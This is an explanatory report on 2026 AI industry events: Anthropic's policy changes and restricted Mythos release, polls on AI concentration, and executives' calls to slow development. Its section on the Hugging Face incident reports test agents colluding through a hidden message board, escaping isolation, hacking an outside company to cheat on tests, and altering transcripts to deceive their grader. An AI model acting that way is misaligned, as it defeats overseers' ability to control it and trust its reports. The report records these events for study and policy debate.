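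Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for their safety and it has yet to match them. To count as "highly capable", a model must be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

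Politics was among these reasons, but it pushed in the opposite direction from the polls on speed. Anthropic was responding to a federal government that put competitiveness and growth first, rather than to public opinion.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, objected that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have visibly broken a promise. Now Anthropic can publish a report calling the risk too high and release the model anyway, which would draw much less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

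They still came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. An escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in the second version, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without similar protections. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. This is a fair defence of the new text, but it doesn't excuse how Anthropic presented the old one, because many people thought the promise was binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

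Six weeks later Anthropic unilaterally withheld its best model, Mythos, and gave hacking as the reason. The new policy, version 3.0, does not seem to have required this. Williams and Freund note that it no longer refers to cyber operations, which the old policy had mentioned only as something to assess.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on the day the company published its new policy and a risk report, but the report did not mention the model. The policy requires these reports to cover internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than its public ones. Commenters in a forum discussion started by the user joanv asked why the report left Mythos out, though one conceded that the danger may not have been clear yet.

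### How Anthropic chose the users

Fortune revealed Mythos's existence in March, after a data leak. Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. In the Linux kernel, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic expected other developers' models to have similar abilities soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix the flaws first.

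Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it chose the partners because so much of the world's software depends on them. Maintainers of open-source software could apply to join. Anthropic expected the partners to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage attacks on their own networks. They shared up to $100 million in free usage, and would then pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote.

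R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argued that a shortage of computing power probably also shaped Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent software, and its service had been unreliable for months. A shortage may well have made it easier to wait, but it would better explain a high price or a waiting list than a programme restricted to defensive security work.

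### How dangerous the model was

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound powerful, so outside evidence matters. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up over previous frontier models. The most thorough review of the public evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), treats finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

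To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos's April score was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so models on the trend would have reached it in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Sceptics who had said the two models were equally good were often relying on tests of an early version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

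It is less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers.

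In April, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that Anthropic had published neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison with conventional tools for finding flaws, R&D World reported. Epoch AI's review partly answers the first complaint, because Epoch AI concluded that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging how serious flaws were. This could save engineers a lot of time even if Mythos found nothing that an older model would have missed. Epoch AI also concluded that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

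### Fewer attackers and fewer owners

A restricted release gives defenders a head start until someone else builds an equally capable model. Epoch AI's estimate suggests this takes about seven months. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That was six months after Glasswing launched, so the estimate looks about right.

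In the meantime, only Anthropic and about fifty organisations could use Mythos. Many people outside the group still benefited, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, a hospital that runs Windows gets the fix too. But the hospital could not use Mythos to check its own software, and it had no say in which flaws the partners looked for first. Several partners were already among the most powerful technology companies in the world, and one of them, Google, competes with Anthropic in building frontier models. Admitting more organisations would have spread these advantages but increased the risk of misuse.

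Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, imagined an excluded reader complaining that the companies were centralising AI and keeping the powerful models for themselves. He answered that the reader was right but should not have expected anything else. He thought only three to five developers could build such a system within the next few months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, supported the restriction and noted that Anthropic could have used the flaws itself and chose not to, but he wondered who would decide when to let more people in. Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work, but in practice Anthropic kept making the decisions.

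American voters might well have approved of Anthropic restricting access to the model, since most respondents to the AI Policy Institute's September 2023 poll put keeping AI from bad actors ahead of sharing its benefits. But nobody had asked voters whether Anthropic should decide who gets access.

### Banks, businesses and governments

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that after the announcement, German banks consulted authorities and security experts about the risks, and the Bank of England commented on testing for AI risks. These banks were worried about attacks, which is different from asking for the model. By late May, some of Anthropic's customers were uneasy too, according to *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (Olson, 2026). Anthropic had just invited the heads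 of 50 large European companies to meet Amodei at a mansion in Oxfordshire. They could have used the meeting to press for access, but the meeting itself is not evidence that they did.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that the White House had ignored earlier warnings and was "racing to deal with the situation" in April. The think tank IAPS urged policymakers in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat Mythos as a national security risk. A government that sees the model this way has reason to restrict access further, as the American government did in June.

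Access widened twice, but probably not because of complaints. It widened with the public release in June, and again in October, when Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Anthropic had foreshadowed both steps in the original Glasswing announcement, before excluded organisations had anything to complain about. It said then that it wanted customers eventually to use models of this class, once it had tested new safeguards on a less dangerous one, and that security professionals would be able to apply for exemptions from those safeguards. Complaints could have made Anthropic act sooner, but there is no sign that they did.

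### The public version

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, nine weeks after saying that only selected organisations could have Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) quoted Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as saying the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

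The safeguards use separate programs called classifiers to detect requests in risky areas such as hacking and biology. When they flag one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead of Fable. Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. Penn admitted the classifiers might block some harmless requests at first.

As a result, the public got a better model for programming and office work but hardly any of the hacking ability that had made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic reported in its technical documentation that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Anthropic released the unscreened version, Mythos 5, only to the small group of vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview.

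Three days later, US export controls forced Anthropic to disable both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a workaround. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. The American and British governments had both helped test the safeguards before launch, so the American government already knew about Fable when it issued the order.

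### What Anthropic gave up, and why

In a post on 21 October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money but made AI safer. One was holding back Mythos-class models from February to June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He also said the delay gave companies time to prepare, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of the post.

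Amodei gave no figure for the lead, and he was answering a critic at the time, so the dates are firmer evidence. Fable 5 was released 105 days after the first internal use on 24 February. That is a long time for an AI company to keep its best product from most customers, and the delay must have lost it some sales. It probably did much less harm to research, because Anthropic's own staff used Mythos throughout.

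The restriction was still a real decision that customers could see, and it probably cost Anthropic money. Public opinion does not seem to have been a cause. Anthropic did not mention public opinion in April or June, and neither did Amodei in October, when claiming to have listened to the public might have helped him. A majority had long wanted slower AI, so that preference cannot explain why Anthropic restricted this model after releasing so many others. The model's hacking ability can explain it, and Epoch AI's review supports the view that this ability was unusual. In 2019, four years before the first polls asking voters whether to pause AI, OpenAI also initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it was unsure what the model might do.

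Business opinion is harder to rule out as an influence. If criminals had used Mythos to break into the systems of Anthropic's customers, those customers would have blamed Anthropic, and its managers must have known that. Anthropic also released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and charged twice as much for it as for Opus 4.8. Investors would have liked to see the company's best model on sale, but Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to release it once it trusted the safeguards, whatever investors said.

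## Spring and summer 2026: views on a few companies controlling AI

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos because nobody else was offering a model as good at hacking. How much power a company gets from such a lead depends on how big the lead is and how long it lasts.

### How far ahead the leaders are

By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI led the field. Google had no model that matched GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at tasks such as creating software, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The newsletter Interconnects, looking back on 2025, counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. A survey of large businesses by the venture-capital firm a16z found spending even more concentrated, with about 56% going to OpenAI. Respondents expected Anthropic and Google to keep gaining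 in 2026, however.

Most of the competition from outside this group comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a capability index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, was at a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

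Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind private models is the one that matters for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5, the model Ergo has now matched. If Mythos Preview was already about as capable as Fable 5, Ergo is more than nine months behind what Anthropic had internally.

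Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in overall capability. In October 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag in overall capability at four months. The cybersecurity gap seems to be narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months in the British government's tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

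A shorter lag in months can still mean an equal or larger gap in capability, because models now improve more in a month than they used to. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, where he estimated that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was about six months behind. A three-month lead could be decisive in a fast takeoff, though it may hardly matter to a company buying a customer-service chatbot.

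Downloading a large model is also much easier than running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end AI chips to run, or at least 64 in the configuration that the non-profit Mozilla lists. It also reports that the best open model able to run on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on one index. Open weights therefore weaken a few companies' control of the models more than their control of computing power.

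Open models are nevertheless popular where developers can easily switch. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, eight of the ten most used in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. But Tom's Hardware reports that closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are about a year apart, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch. Still, cheap models could plausibly handle much of the traffic while earning little of the revenue.

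### Big Tech and big government

In June 2026, 52% of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, and 47% saw big government that way. In 2019, big government had led by 58% to 35%. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports the results, from interviews with 1,002 registered voters picked at random from a national voter file. The margin of error is 3 points for each percentage and about 6 for the difference between the two, so the five-point lead could be due to chance, but the change since 2019 is far too large to be.

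Chris Anderson, one of the two pollsters, linked the change to AI. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House does not explain it. But the polls were seven years apart, and voters may also have been thinking of social media, online shopping or the politics of particular billionaires.

The same poll gives a reason to doubt that fear of AI explains much of voters' growing suspicion of technology companies, because voters also seem to have become more comfortable with AI. Asked for their feelings about AI in their own words, 10% said they were afraid of it or thought it dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. The share calling it innovative or helpful rose from 7% to 14%. Fox News also found that 79% felt they controlled technology rather than the reverse, the same as nearly 30 years ago.

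When a second poll asked about power directly, 71% said that Big Tech companies and their chief executives had too much, and 2% said too little. YouGov interviewed 1,275 adults for the poll between 6 and 13 July on behalf of the Little Tech Association. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*, which first reported the results, adds that 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies and 3% opposed it. The other 29% took neither side, so opinion is less settled than it would seem from the 3% alone.

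The sponsor represents about 200 smaller technology companies, and its largest funders include the startup investor Y Combinator and the reviews site Yelp. Its director, Harry Godfrey, said Americans wanted "competition, not consolidation". The antitrust answers support this, but the answers about trust fit it less well. Fewer than one in five people trusted Big Tech to manage the development and deployment of AI, but nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included small businesses. Many people who want Google to have less power apparently would not want a startup to have it instead.

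It is also unclear which companies respondents had in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI are young companies, and someone who hears "Big Tech" may think first of Amazon or Meta. In a separate annual survey of corporate reputations, people distinguished between AI companies, and party affiliation mattered more than it had before (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026.

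### Feeling in control

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) that people most want to feel in control. Its evidence covers several kinds of control. In focus groups, young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers to companies and employers. Among business owners and senior executives, 86% agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority, and 56% were concerned that competitors would benefit from models trained on their data. But when asked which worried them more, voters leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

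FAI gave no sample sizes for these results, so they are more useful for understanding what people mean by "control" than for measuring opinion. Drivers who want to keep their jobs, companies that want to protect their customer records and voters who want an off switch all want control, but two or three companies could satisfy all of them while owning every frontier model. The young people's worry about employers comes closest to an objection to a few companies controlling AI.

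Executives also dislike depending on one supplier. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026, and 71% said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. In Box's *Flexible architecture prevents AI lock-in*, 68% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about being tied to a single model or provider. The software company Zapier reported 81%, but that figure includes people who were only "a little" concerned. Box and Zapier both promote their own software as a remedy for this dependence, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

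The consultancy BCG heard the same worry from chief executives, who asked whether they were committing too much, too soon, to one platform. The worry is about prices, outages and bargaining power. A company can largely fix it by buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but that doesn't increase the number of companies at the frontier. In Box's survey, 44% already thought using several models was the best way to scale up AI, and 23% said they standardised on one.

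### Who builds superintelligence

Some pollsters have come closer to asking whether companies should hold superintelligence. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% opposed companies building it. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. That suggests many of the 58% feared the AI itself more than the company that would own it, but the question does not separate the two, since someone who would be happy for a public laboratory to build superintelligence could have given the same answer as someone who wants nobody to build it.

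A question from the AI Policy Institute has a similar limitation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June, 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should have to demonstrate control over an AI smarter than humans before they build one. A monopolist could meet that condition. The same voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but they could hold that view and still accept a few companies controlling AI.

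In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 74% of adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, and 37% were concerned that it could end the human race. At least half of those worried about corporate power were therefore not worried about extinction, which is the clearest sign that people worry about concentration in its own right. But respondents may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots, which could also concentrate power, rather than superintelligence.

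A pollster could separate these attitudes by splitting the sample into three groups and asking one about a private company building superintelligence, another about an international public laboratory, and the third about dozens of competing companies. People would be objecting to superintelligence itself if opposition were the same in all three groups, and to the owner if it fell sharply for the public laboratory.

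### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected by 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that almost 70% thought frontier AI laboratories would be the most powerful nonstate actors, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state.

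These are forecasts, so experts could give the same answer whether they dread or welcome powerful laboratories. The first result compares laboratories with bodies such as oil companies, charities and armed groups, which are easier to surpass in power than governments. The second covers all nonstate actors, so it could also include hackers who gain leverage over the state by using a downloaded model.

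Among the experts, 46% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to stay with a few actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and nonstate actors. Brandt and Segal think the first group expects progress to keep depending on ever larger models, which only a few can afford, and the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Although Kimi K3 is an open model, it fits the first view. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and Mowshowitz attributes many of its gains to its size.

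If the same experts answered both questions, at least a fifth of them expected both that frontier AI would spread to dozens of actors and that the laboratories would become the most powerful nonstate actors. They may have thought that a company with the most customers and computing power would stay powerful even after others could build similar models. If so, having more developers would disperse power less than one might expect.

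The experts also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. Brandt and Segal say the shift of power is already happening, and cite the June 2026 G7 summit, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined world leaders. Attending a summit gives a chief executive a chance to persuade leaders, but it does not show that any government yielded. Only 5% of the experts expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

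### Speed and concentration in one question

No pollster seems to have asked voters to choose between slower progress and wider ownership. The nearest attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters. Asked to choose between two visions of AI, 80% preferred one in which humans stay in charge and society prevents concentration of power, while 10% preferred one in which AI progress moves fast, developers avoid heavy rules and markets decide what works.

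The winning vision also included protection for children, strong privacy rights and holding companies accountable for harm, so a parent who cared only about protecting children would have chosen it. More importantly, people could not choose fast progress by many companies or slow progress by a few, so their answers don't show whether speed or the number of companies matters more to them.

The same survey also asked about the two subjects separately. On concentration, 69% wanted to prevent AI monopolies and have the benefits shared broadly, while 16% thought concentration natural and did not want policy to punish size. On superintelligence, another 69% agreed with prohibiting it until there is a broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, with strong public support. It's tempting to conclude that 69% of voters want both. If shares $a$ and $b$ of the same people hold two views,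 the share who hold both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le \text{both} \le \min(a,b)$$

With $a = b = 0.69$, the share of people who gave both answers could be anywhere from 38% to 69%. The institute could narrow this range by publishing how the two answers overlapped.

Combining different polls is less reliable still. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October survey in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. If that sample represents the same public as the Little Tech Association's, in which 71% said Big Tech was too powerful, then between 35% and 64% of people hold both views. Even an exact count of those people would not show which concern they would put first if they had to choose.

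### Few developers or many

A small number of developers is easier to oversee. A government could station inspectors at four companies, but not with everybody who downloads a model. A company can also correct or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. This would matter less if open models had good safeguards. The open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

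Epoch AI later showed that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned the security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code for these fixes before users receive the update. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim.

It could also be easier for a few companies to agree to slow down than for many. If each company had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, three companies would all keep it 73% of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$), while twenty would all keep it only 12% of the time. In reality, each company's choice depends on what the others do, so one company's defection gives the others a reason to defect, but companies that can watch each other closely might all keep the agreement.

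The case for more developers is that a few companies could use their position to raise prices, refuse customers or press governments for favourable rules. The experts' fear of regulatory capture directly counters the argument about oversight, since regulators may find four rich companies very hard to discipline even if they are easy to inspect. If those companies agreed to go slower, they could also use the agreement to keep others out.

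Depending on a few companies also has practical disadvantages. When the American government's June order led Anthropic to disable two models, its customers lost them overnight, while people running a downloaded model could keep using it. The Hindustan Times article says that Washington's unpredictable approach to access encouraged companies to adopt Chinese open models. Price also encouraged them, as a typical test task cost $2.75 with Fable and $0.04 with the most capable system from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Users can also modify open models for their own needs, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions.

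More competitors may push everyone to go faster. The Hindustan Times article describes Anthropic and OpenAI as having to move fast to stay slightly ahead of open-weight rivals. Mowshowitz complains that people use each Chinese success to argue against regulation and to urge American companies to drop their precautions. A few companies can race as hard as many, but they can more easily arrange a slowdown if they want one or a government demands it.

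*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) suggests that the choice is already disappearing, because it matters little which fifty organisations Anthropic picks if everybody can soon download comparable hacking ability. This goes too far, since six months is enough time to fix many serious flaws, which was the purpose of restricting Mythos. But open-weight progress does mean that a capability will stay among a few companies only temporarily unless they keep moving ahead, which is what people who want a slowdown object to.

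### Wanting slower progress and wider ownership

A voter can, without contradiction, want the government to limit the training of more powerful models and also to make companies share the profits from existing ones or let many firms build products on them. Neither sharing profits nor letting other firms build products requires more companies to train frontier models. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles the Future of Life Institute's February survey tested, combines the two aims. It opposes AI monopolies, as its text in Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows, and calls for independent bodies with the power to prohibit highly autonomous systems. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

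The two aims conflict when wider ownership means more organisations building frontier models. Breaking up a leading laboratory under antitrust law would reduce its power but could leave two laboratories racing each other. Publishing the weights of the best model would give everyone access to it, including competitors, who would then have a better starting point for the next one.

A pause would raise the same problem, and its effects would depend on whom it covered. If only the leading American companies stopped training, Moonshot might catch up with their public models in about three months. It could take longer if, as Mowshowitz thinks, Kimi K3 learned partly from Claude's outputs, because Moonshot would have no new Claude to learn from. Ownership would spread, but other companies would soon push the frontier forward. If the pause covered everyone, progress would slow much more, and the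 companies leading when it began would keep their lead.

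## June to September 2026: AI company heads call for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every other leading developer did the same. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had agreed that AI development should go more slowly. Most voters had been telling pollsters this since 2023, but that doesn't show that the executives were responding to them.

### Anthropic's offer in June

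On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI) by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark thought slowing AI down would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. They expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

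This promise did not require Anthropic to do anything at the time, because nobody had a way to verify a pause. Favaro and Clark explained that a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. Companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic could have paused alone right away, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mostly just change which company was in the lead.

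Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares a few days earlier, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the offer a rhetorical play ahead of the listing. He said the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take, according to Outlook Business. Clark, however, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to "give people a sense of what's coming" and to reach lawmakers early. If Clark is right, Anthropic was trying to influence opinion more than it was responding to it.

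In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a law that would require outside tests of the most powerful models and let the government block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. He compared this to aviation regulation. He thought stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but did not want to get ahead of the evidence. The Decoder reported that he also called public concern about AI justified. He had not yet concluded that Anthropic should slow down.

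### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

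The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a shared software repository and used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to solve honestly. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to look for some of the answers there. Around 700 agents took part in the attack, and one ran code on another company's systems, according to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026). The agents also altered the transcripts of their work to deceive the program grading them.

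OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's three-person team found agents deliberately sacrificing their own success for the group's. There were too many records for the team to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators did not notice the model lying, but were not confident they would have. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, thought the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

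The incident slowed OpenAI down, though accounts differ on how. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident made the company pause training, while Agence France-Presse reported a pause in testing. A pause in testing would slow the company less, because it can stop testing a model's hacking skills for a few weeks without delaying its next model much. OpenAI also told reporters that it had slowed some research while improving its security and monitoring.

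### Altman and the employees' petition

A week after the disclosure, Altman said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to "harden" around new capabilities. In computer security, hardening a system means making it more difficult to attack, so Altman was probably asking for time to build defences rather than time for people to decide whether they wanted the technology. He added that a slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion among the leading laboratories, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

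On the same day, 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their concern was AI research carried out by AI, though some news reports described the petition as a call to slow the release of advanced models. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the petition's broad support partly to this, since people could sign without believing it was time to slow down.

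Mowshowitz quotes a count of signatures from that evening, compared with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares of staff who signed are small, but the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. The other 90% of Anthropic's staff did not necessarily disagree, since some may never have received an invitation to sign.

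Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, so it's hard to describe it as employees putting pressure on their bosses. Amodei signed it. Altman didn't, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

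### Jacob Coxon resigns

Coxon's resignation on 8 September was much less comfortable for management. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved because he considered Anthropic more cautious, but he now wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

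Coxon also claimed that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, largely agreed. He said that he and others there did worry about this, and he put the chance of it happening within ten years above 10%.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) says that week "broke into the public consciousness" and describes a surge of public and congressional outrage. On 9 September Anthropic also disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into a real organisation during tests. On 11 September, a day before Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced development, preferably together with the rest of the industry.

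### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said he had been convinced by the drastically faster progress of AI since about the summer, which came mainly from AI's increasing ability to build the next generation of AI, and by the Hugging Face incident. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

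Public opinion was not one of Amodei's reasons for changing his mind, though he wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use AI and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when most voters already wanted slower development, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

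He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among companies in democracies.** They agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stop them.
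3. **International coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, that both sides can verify.

Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately, and evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves. They could tell the public if Anthropic broke a promise to slow down, but Anthropic had not yet promised any particular pace.

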